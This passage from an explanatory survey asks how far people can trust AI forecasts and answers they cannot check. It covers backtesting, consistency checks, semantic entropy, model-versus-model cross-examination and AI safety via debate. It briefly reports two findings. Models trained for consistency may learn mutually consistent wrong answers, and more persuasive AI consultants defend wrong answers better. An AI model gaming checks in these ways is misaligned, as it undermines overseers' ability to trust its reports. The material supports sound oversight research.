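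The summer difference is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). The choice of bots still matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Four of the professionals also beat every individual bot. In September 2026, an AI finished first for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition open to hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

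Together these results justify trusting the best systems about as much as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. It is less clear how far that trust should extend to other questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of that year. One explanation is that AI capabilities rise together, so that many missed forecasts come from one large mistake. If so, we would learn much less about a forecaster from 100 such questions than from 100 unrelated ones.

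### Testing on events that have already happened

Researchers can avoid the wait by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events that should not appear in its training data. For example, they might take a model whose training data end in 2024 and ask it who would win an election in 2025.

The difficulty is keeping the outcome from the model. Its training data may run past the stated cutoff date, and if it searches the web, a page with an old date may contain newer text. Telling the model to ignore the outcome does not solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the answer.

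The same review casts doubt on several claims that AI had beaten human forecasters. One claim was based on 177 past questions, where the model had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd had 0.0952. But the researchers had corrected the model's probabilities and not the crowd's. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd. An informal attempt to reproduce the result on other questions also failed.

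The choice of questions can distort a backtest even if nothing leaks. For example, if the question "Will this drug win approval by 2035?" has already resolved in 2026, the answer is almost certainly yes, since a no usually has to wait until 2035. A collection of resolved questions therefore contains too many that ended early with a yes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues avoided this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) by using only market questions whose original closing date also fell within the test period. They also generated questions from news articles. Most of these questions would resolve to yes, because newspapers mainly report things that happened. To reduce this bias, they had a language model change key details, such as the people or places in a question.

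Developers can also tune a system to a particular set of past questions. The Hindustan Times describes firms that rerun their bots on old events to see which changes would have improved the forecasts. That is a sensible way to build a forecaster, but the firm then needs new questions to find out how good the forecaster is.

Careful backtests can still be informative. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that some systems that did well under a strict date limit later did well on questions about events that had not yet happened. One had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest and 0.100 on 64 live questions. But a backtest can only include kinds of events that have occurred before. Paleka and colleagues point out that before 2020 there were no suitable past results for testing forecasts about pandemics.

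### Records of models already replaced

A model's record takes time to build, and people may be using a different model by then. ForecastBench places a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after submission. If the leading model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks, a typical leader would lose the lead at about the time its ForecastBench results appeared. By the time a one-year forecast resolved, the lead would have changed about seven times.

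An outdated record can make people trust a system too little as well as too much. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's professionals beat the bots by 20 points. Anyone still relying on that result in spring 2026 would have underestimated the newer bots, which trailed by just over one point.

Keeping the old model only partly solves the problem, because its knowledge goes out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models current information reduced the decline but did not remove it.

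One could instead treat the record as evidence about the developer's method. Cassi AI, for example, has kept roughly the same design since January 2026 while improving how the system gathers and organises information. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument for makers whose earlier products had all worked. It again assumes that the next product resembles the previous ones.

### From months to decades

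Many important forecasts concern events years or decades away, and a good record over a few months may be little evidence that a forecaster will get them right. The best evidence on long-range accuracy comes from human forecasters. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions covered the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. The researchers chose slow-changing topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

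Specialists predicted nuclear proliferation better than generalists did, but they had no such advantage on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives AUROC scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on proliferation over 25 years, compared with 0.86 on the easiest border questions, which looked only five years ahead. The subject could matter more than how far ahead a forecast looks, and a single rule such as "halve your confidence every ten years" would have failed on at least one of the two topics. The specialists' advantage on proliferation also grew as forecasts looked further ahead, so a short-range comparison would have understated it.

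These figures are encouraging, but according to the paper, the questions were probably relatively easy and the forecasters unusually gifted. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that even if the results hold for people in general, we can't infer from them how AI systems would do.

Old forecasts are also hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has examined long-range forecasting, found that many were too vague. Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable, for example if a government stops collecting the statistic that would settle it. For forecasts that resolve too far in the future, Paleka and colleagues propose checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. The next section describes this method.

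### Outcomes that a decision prevents

Sometimes people prevent an outcome by acting on the forecast. Suppose a system gives each of 100 suspects a 60% chance of committing another crime if a judge releases them before trial. The judge jails 70 and releases 30, of whom 9 reoffend. That 30% rate doesn't show that the system exaggerated the danger, because the judge may have picked the 30 safest suspects using information the system lacked. If all 100 had gone free, between 9 and 79 would have reoffended, depending on what the jailed suspects would have done, and the 60 that the system predicted is well within that range.

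People can learn less about such a system the more they trust it. If the judge jailed everyone whom the system rated above 50%, no one would ever find out whether those high-risk forecasts were right. As with the drug company's unchecked answers, waiting longer would not help, because none of the cases with outcomes would be comparable to the cases without them.

A forecast can also bring about the event it predicts. Mint's opinion article *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* gives the example of investors who expect a currency to fall, sell it, and so cause the fall. If they sold because they trusted an AI system's forecast, their trust would match the outcome only because they had acted on it.

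Forecasters can state the action as a condition, as in "60% if released". This clarifies what the number means, but the forecast still resolves only if the judge releases the suspect. Prediction markets have the same problem and must refund bets when the condition isn't met. (Markets for questions that never resolve come up later, with agreement between systems.) Good results on ordinary questions also may not carry over to conditional ones. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions.

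The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study such forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game and change one decision, so they can observe both outcomes. A judge could get similar evidence by releasing some high-risk suspects at random, though few people would accept that. In either case, someone has to assume that the results carry over, from the game to the real world or from the randomly released suspects to later ones.

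### Errors that cannot safely be awaited

For some forecasts, the outcome that would reveal an error is the disaster that people wanted to avoid. Bowkis and colleagues contrast research on AI safety with physics. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Physics could survive decades of error, but if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, its developers may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

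Suppose one assessor puts the chance that a new system causes a catastrophe at 0.1%, and another puts it at 1%. If the system causes no catastrophe, their Brier penalties differ by less than 0.0001, so the outcome provides little evidence about which assessor was more accurate. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 independent releases without a catastrophe. If the risk were 1%, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe in those 300 releases.

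Near misses and smaller failures can provide evidence sooner, but an assessor who uses them has to assume that they indicate how likely large failures are, and can't confirm this by waiting for a large one.

### When waiting is enough

The drug company could reasonably use delayed outcomes to decide how much to trust forecasts of how many patients will join each trial next month. New outcomes arrive every month, errors do little harm, and the system is unlikely to change much in between. The company can test the linking assumption by predicting how accurate the next batch of forecasts will be, then checking that prediction against the results. It can also learn whether the forecasts are informative by comparing the system's Brier score with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

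The company can't do the same when it takes ten years to find out whether a new drug works. By then it will have replaced the system many times. If it drops every drug that the system rates poorly, it will also never learn which of those would have worked. It could run trials on a few of them, chosen at random, and so build a record that covers both groups, but that record would still describe the old system. Each drug either works or doesn't, so it makes sense to say that trust in the forecast is too high or too low. But the company has to choose its level of trust now, and it can't use the definition to do that without assuming that some earlier record applies.

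Waiting helps even less with a mathematical argument that no one can follow, because no future event will settle whether it is valid.

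## Logical consistency across related answers

People can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Suppose a forecasting system gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one figure would have to be wrong, and anyone could see this before the first match.

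Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, build a general method on this idea, meant for systems that outperform everyone who might check them. The tester looks for questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on that stand in some relation *P*, chosen so that the correct answers *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on must stand in a relation *Q*:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(y_1, y_2, \dots)$$

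In the example, *P* is the fact that winning requires surviving the group stage, and *Q* is the rule that winning can't be more probable than surviving the group stage. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. If the system's answers break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which. Kong and colleagues faced the same limit with two models that could not both be calibrated.

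Treating a contradiction as evidence of error requires assuming only that *P* holds and that *Q* follows from it. People can check both assumptions by reading the questions, without knowing any answers. A language model can make mistakes when it writes the related questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had one model write the questions and another filter out faulty groups, then read 50 of the approved groups for each of three relations. They found no mistakes, which by the 3/*n* rule still allows an error rate of up to about 6% for each relation.

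### Counting contradictions

The drug company from earlier could sort its 800 unchecked answers into 400 pairs of related ones, using each answer once. Suppose 60 pairs, or 15%, turn out to be contradictory. Each of those contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 60 of the 800 answers are wrong. In general, if a share *v* of *N* separate pairs is inconsistent:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all answers}} \;\ge\; \frac{vN}{2N} = \frac{v}{2}$$

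At most 740 of the unchecked answers can then be right, which lowers the upper bound on the company's overall accuracy from 99% to 93%. Previously, the company could lower it only by assuming that its unchecked answers were no better than its checked ones.

The pairs can't share answers because one wrong answer can contradict many right ones. If the company compared one answer with ten others and it contradicted all of them, there might be only one mistake. With separate groups of *k* answers instead of pairs, the bound falls to *v*/*k*.

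Consistent pairs don't guarantee a minimum number of right answers. If a system answers "yes" to "Will this drug pass its trial?" and "no" to "Will this drug fail its trial?", the answers are consistent, but both are wrong if the drug fails. The company's 340 consistent pairs could all be right or all be wrong. When every pair consists of a yes-or-no question and its exact opposite, a contradictory pair always contains exactly one right answer. The share of right answers then lies between *v*/2 and 1 − *v*/2, so a system that never contradicts itself could be anywhere from 0% to 100% accurate.

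Probabilities need a different calculation because a forecast of 60% isn't simply right or wrong. Suppose a system gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance, so the two forecasts add up to 1 + *d*, with *d* = 0.2. Whatever the true probabilities are, the average squared difference between them and the forecasts is at least *d*²/4, or 0.01. This error adds at least 0.01 to the expected Brier score, the squared-error penalty from the previous section. The actual increase could be much larger, but we can't tell from the contradiction alone.

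### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Chess is a good test because engines play far better than people. Anyone can see who won a game, but people can't reliably judge an engine's evaluation of a single position. They do know that some changes don't affect who should win, such as rotating the board when there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The table shows how often its ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount.

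| Change that should not matter | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most of the disagreements were small, and some small ones are expected after a recommended move because the game is closer to its end. But about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%) had a serious error in at least one rating. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move that turned out to be a blunder. After the move, its estimate was 0%.

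The *v*/2 bound doesn't apply directly to the rotated boards, because Fluri and colleagues compared each position with seven rotations and reflections of it and recorded the largest difference. If two ratings differ by more than 0.05, at least one of them is off by more than 0.025, so each failure in the first row shows only that at least one of eight ratings was off by that much. The 20.2% failure rate therefore shows that at least 2.5% of the ratings were off by more than 0.025.

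Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The failure rate also depends on how the tester looks for failures. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest contradictions. With 1,600 search steps per position, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.09% of the positions it generated, compared with 0.01% of random ones. It did worse than random search at finding differences above 0.05 (8.9% against 15.0%), because it was looking for large failures. A low failure rate on random positions may therefore offer little protection against someone who deliberately searches for failures.

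Fluri and colleagues also tried the method on bail decisions, asking GPT-3.5-turbo about 1,560 real suspects and then about versions of the same people with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. This shows that something is wrong, even if no one knows who would have reoffended. The other 95% are less informative because, as the researchers point out, the model had only a few facts about each suspect, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule consistently, whether or not the rule is legally correct.

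### Betting against a forecaster

It isn't obvious how to compare a system that breaks one consistency rule with a system that breaks another. Paleka and colleagues measure every contradiction in the same unit, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

They treat each forecast as a price that the trader may change. Moving the price of an event from *p*₀ to *p* earns log *p* − log *p*₀ if the event happens, and log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *p*₀) if it doesn't. Suppose a system gives a drug a 60% chance of passing its trial and a 60% chance of failing. The trader moves both prices to 50%:

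| | Drug passes | Drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Passes", from 60% to 50% | −0.18 | +0.22 |
| "Fails", from 60% to 50% | +0.22 | −0.18 |
| Profit | **+0.04** | **+0.04** |

The trader makes money either way and doesn't need to know anything about the drug. For forecasts *a* and *b* of a statement and its negation, the largest profit the trader can guarantee is:

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

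The profit is zero when *a* + *b* = 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly what forecasts of 50% and 60% yield. The measure gives more weight to errors near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but they yield about 0.057.

They then examined whether forecasters that contradict themselves are also inaccurate, using questions with known outcomes from prediction markets and news articles. For each of ten checks, they calculated the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score across forecasters built on eight language models. A positive correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate.

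The best check used conditional probabilities. The chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, should equal the chance that both happen. On market questions, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. The lowest correlation was −0.36, for the negation check on news questions, where forecasters who contradicted themselves more tended to be slightly more accurate. The same check had a correlation of 0.60 on market questions, so someone who chose it there as a stand-in for accuracy would have been misled on news questions.

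Part of the correlation may exist because better models are better at both tasks, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. For comparison, they report that error rates on MMLU, the exam benchmark that Bowman and colleagues used, had a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score on market questions and 0.38 on news questions, although MMLU doesn't test forecasting. The guaranteed profit, averaged over all ten checks, had only slightly higher correlations, at 0.62 and 0.49. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical tests, reached 0.85 and 0.66. The sample of forecasters was small, so these differences may not hold for newer systems.

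### More consistent but not always more accurate

If contradictions caused inaccuracy, removing them should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. Their program generates related questions, gets a forecast for each, and replaces the original forecast with the one the trader would choose. It can repeat the process on its own output. After four rounds, the results on news questions were as follows.

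| Rule enforced | Failures of that rule | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.185 |
| A statement and its negation add up to 100% | 43% → 9% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 27% → 3% | 0.175 |
| Both of the above | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.202 |
| A forecast equals the weighted average of its conditional forecasts | 27% → 20% | 0.173 |

Every correction made the forecasts more consistent on the rule it enforced, but accuracy improved in two cases and got worse in two. Enforcing the negation rule also increased failures of a rule about the probability that two events both happen, from 20% to 65%. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large differences between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

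A forecaster can pass consistency checks without trying to forecast. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrase and weighted averages, as Paleka and colleagues note. It fails the rule for conditional probabilities, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. But a forecaster could pass every logical check, including that one, by inventing a complete story of the future, however absurd, and giving 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else.

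Yuan and colleagues ran similar tests with a newer system, GPT-5.1 with access to web search. When they asked it about an event and its opposite separately, the forecasts typically missed 100% by about 22 percentage points. They compared several remedies on ForecastBench questions:

| Remedy | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nesting (as in the World Cup example) |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reconciles the forecasts, without training | +4.0% (worse) | −100% |
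| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −53% |
| A trained model reconciles the forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |

The trained model improved accuracy the most but left some contradictions, while the untrained language model removed all of them and made the forecasts worse. The trained model was trained on earlier questions with known outcomes, and its input also included the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement shrank to 2.7%. Its success therefore doesn't show that consistency alone improves accuracy.

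Forecasts can be moved to the nearest consistent probabilities without knowing any outcomes, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this to help a little. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse, but the total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more. The total error falls for any consistent true probabilities. But the guarantee doesn't cover each forecast separately, so in the second case a user who needed only the first one would be worse off.

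Accuracy seems to bring consistency more reliably than the other way round. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from the news. They rewarded it for accurate, well-calibrated answers and report that it also improved greatly on consistency tests for long-range forecasts.

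Studies disagree somewhat about how common contradictions still are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably, which is hard to reconcile with the gaps that Yuan and colleagues found in GPT-5.1. As models get better at passing a check, it becomes less useful for deciding which of them to trust.

### Asking the same question ten times

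A simpler consistency test is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer that a model has more or less made up may differ each time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask for ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version, with *p*<sub>c</sub> as the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is:

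$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If seven mean one thing and three another, it is about 0.61, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.3. In one of the paper's examples, a model sometimes names the right molecular target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. High entropy is a sign to the user that the answer depends on chance.

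Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for picking out wrong answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Measuring variation in exact wording rather than meaning gave 0.69. Semantic entropy can be computed without knowing the correct answers, but working out how much to trust an answer with an entropy of 0.61 requires questions whose correct answers are known.

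Farquhar and colleagues say that their entropy measure detects only arbitrary errors. A model that has learned a common misconception, or that reasons badly in the same way every time, may give the same wrong answer ten times and score an entropy of zero. Drawing a thousand answers would only provide a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer.

These repeated errors are a serious weakness. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that they remain as common, or become more common, as models get larger. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites the study's AUROC for semantic entropy, which was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that didn't. He also cites an audit by Ding (2026), in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80%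 of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because Ding didn't record exact model versions. Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%.

In his own experiment, Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, each with and without lengthy reasoning before answering. He measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. This probability was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on a set of mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond.

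Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, by a factor of 2.7 on average. Users therefore see fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones are harder to detect by asking again. The two models had 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in the largest systems.

Consistency can also mislead someone who is choosing between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related questions, and how vulnerable they were to a set of known medical mistakes. Among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, the more consistent ones tended to be more vulnerable. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model would make mistakes.

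### Agreement among witnesses

Philosophers have asked more generally whether beliefs are more likely to be true when they fit together. In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave the example of several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. We may doubt each of them, but their agreement is hard to explain unless the story is true.

In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson examines what this argument requires. The witnesses must be independent, and each must have some credibility alone. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of working before anyone reports on it. If it works, a report will say so with probability *r*, and if it doesn't, a report will wrongly say that it does with probability *f*. After *n* independent reports that it works, the odds are:

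$$\frac{P(\text{works} \mid n \text{ reports})}{P(\text{fails} \mid n \text{ reports})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\left(\frac{r}{f}\right)^{n}$$

With *r* = 80% and *f* = 20%, each independent report multiplies the odds that the drug works by four. Later reports that copy the first add no evidence. If *r* equals *f*, a report is equally likely whether or not the drug works, so agreement among reports doesn't change the odds.

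| Reports that the drug works | Independent and credible | Copies of one credible report | Independent but not credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% | 10% |

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann prove in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the sources are independent and somewhat credible. Which set is more likely to be true can depend on how reliable the sources are, so someone who wants to turn coherence into a level of trust has to know something about reliability first.

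Repeated answers from one model don't meet the independence condition. The random choices behind each answer are independent, but the model's knowledge and misconceptions are the same every time. If a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and always makes the same mistake on each of the other 20, its repeated answers will agree on all 100. Seeing the same answer ten times then gives a user no more reason to believe it than seeing it once.

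### How much a passed check is worth

Related questions can be more informative than repeated ones, because a wrong answer to one need not fit a wrong answer to another. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which both answers are right, and *w* the share of the remaining pairs that are consistent anyway. The rate of contradictions, and the chance that a consistent pair is fully right, are:

$$v = (1-a)(1-w), \qquad P(\text{both right} \mid \text{consistent}) = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,w}$$

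A tester can count the contradictions but can't observe *a* or *w* without correct answers. Many combinations of the two produce the same count:

| Pairs with both answers right (*a*) | Faulty pairs that still look consistent (*w*) | Contradictory pairs (*v*) | Consistent pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 4% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 4% | 83% |
| 60% | 90% | 4% | 63% |
| 0% | 96% | 4% | 0% |

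To choose a row, one could estimate *w* on questions with known answers and assume that errors on uncheckable questions are just as likely to cause contradictions. The consistency results can't confirm this linking assumption, which is needed to trust consistent answers and is much stronger than the one needed to trust a contradiction.

Training may also make the assumption less plausible. If developers reward a model for consistency, it may learn to give wrong answers that agree with each other, which would raise *w* without raising *a*. Paleka and colleagues warn of this and suggest training a second system to look for checks that the first will fail. Harder and more varied checks are more likely to expose contradictions among wrong answers, so passing them is better evidence, though it is still hard to say how much better.

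The most useful related questions are those whose answers people can check. Suppose a mathematical argument too long for anyone to follow concludes that an equation has no solutions. A computer can test the equation for all numbers up to a billion, and a single solution would show that the argument is invalid. If the computer finds none, the equation may still have a larger solution. Even if the conclusion is true, the argument may contain a mistake that no test of the equation could reveal.

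## Cross-examination and debate before a judge

A lawyer chooses each question based on the witness's last answer and keeps asking about the parts of the story that seem weakest, whereas a tester who checks consistency usually picks the related questions in advance. The lawyer's method suggests another definition of calibrated trust, in which we trust an answer to the extent that it survives hostile questioning.

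Questions chosen this way can expose a mistake much sooner, but only if the questioner can tell from each answer where to look next. Suppose a false account contains one mistake among 1,024 details. Someone who checks ten details from a fixed list has about a 1% chance of finding it. A questioner who can tell from each answer which half of the remaining details contains the mistake will find it in ten questions, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

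### One model questions another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple form of cross-examination, in which one language model questions another about a claim it has made. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before it declares the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the model said Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim. The same model can play both parts with different instructions.

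The table shows GPT-3's results when it examined its own claims and took a majority vote over three examinations. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Claims that were right | Wrong claims rejected | Surviving claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 74% | 72% | 91% |
| Simple facts (PopQA) | 44% | 71% | 69% |

The examiner caught about the same share of wrong claims in both sets. Claims that survived cross-examination were still much more likely to be correct in the trivia set, because GPT-3 had been right more often there to begin with. Nobody can measure that starting accuracy when the claims can't be checked, and the same problem arises with consistency checks.

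The follow-up questions also helped only slightly. Without them, a single examination of GPT-3 scored 0.2 to 3.9 points lower on F1, which combines the share of wrong claims caught with the share of rejections that were deserved. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first batch of questions, which is close to an ordinary consistency test. Cohen and colleagues report a large loss without the follow-up questions, but they compare that version with the vote over three examinations.

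The method has the same weakness as those tests. Cohen and colleagues read some of the examinations closely. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had given further wrong answers. They suggest that the model had learned a set of false facts that fit together.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

A debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing the mistake. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the basic game:

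1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss.

The game is meant for training. After many debates, a system could answer questions without debating them, so a user might have to trust an answer that no opponent had challenged.

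The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false answer, while the opponent needs to expose only one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob disputes her count, so she has to say how many are in each half of the range, and he picks the half where she is wrong.

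| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge only had to check that her counts added up and test one number. A range of about a million numbers would have to be halved 20 times instead of four, but the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had given the right counts throughout, any half Bob disputed would have led to a number she was right about.

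Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, which the judge may be able to follow without understanding all its terms. The debaters might then help the judge check a proof that no one could check as a whole. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but is flawed.

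### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues also prove a result about how much a judge could learn from perfect debaters. They replace the human judge with a procedure *H* that finishes in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A single system can convince such a judge only by presenting evidence that the judge can check directly. In a debate, Alice needs an opening statement $x_0$ that works against every reply $x_1$ from Bob, given her best next statement $x_2$, and so on:

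$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

The theorem shows that debates of this kind can settle every yes-or-no question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with as much computing power as they need, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also requires enough statements in the debate, though the number needed grows only polynomially. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments.

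### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model argued before a judge for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Only the debaters could read the story. For comparison, other judges worked with a consultant, a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

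| Judges | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and selecting the one that another model predicted would win. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Greater persuasiveness apparently made consultants better at defending wrong answers, while in debates it gave the right answer a larger advantage.

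Human judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultations, and tended to be underconfident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and got 94% of those right.

These judges could rely on a program that marked each quotation that appeared word for word in the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without those marks, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. The debates worked partly because they could end in a claim that the program had already checked.

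*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage.

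Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use an assistant. Judges believed a lone consultant equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debates, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice but slightly worse at accepting a right one.

### Stronger debaters and human judges

Newer studies test judges who already hold beliefs about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a consultant lowered it by 1.3%.

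*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, and each judge chose between a true statement and a false one before and after the intervention. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though that group had started ten points higher.

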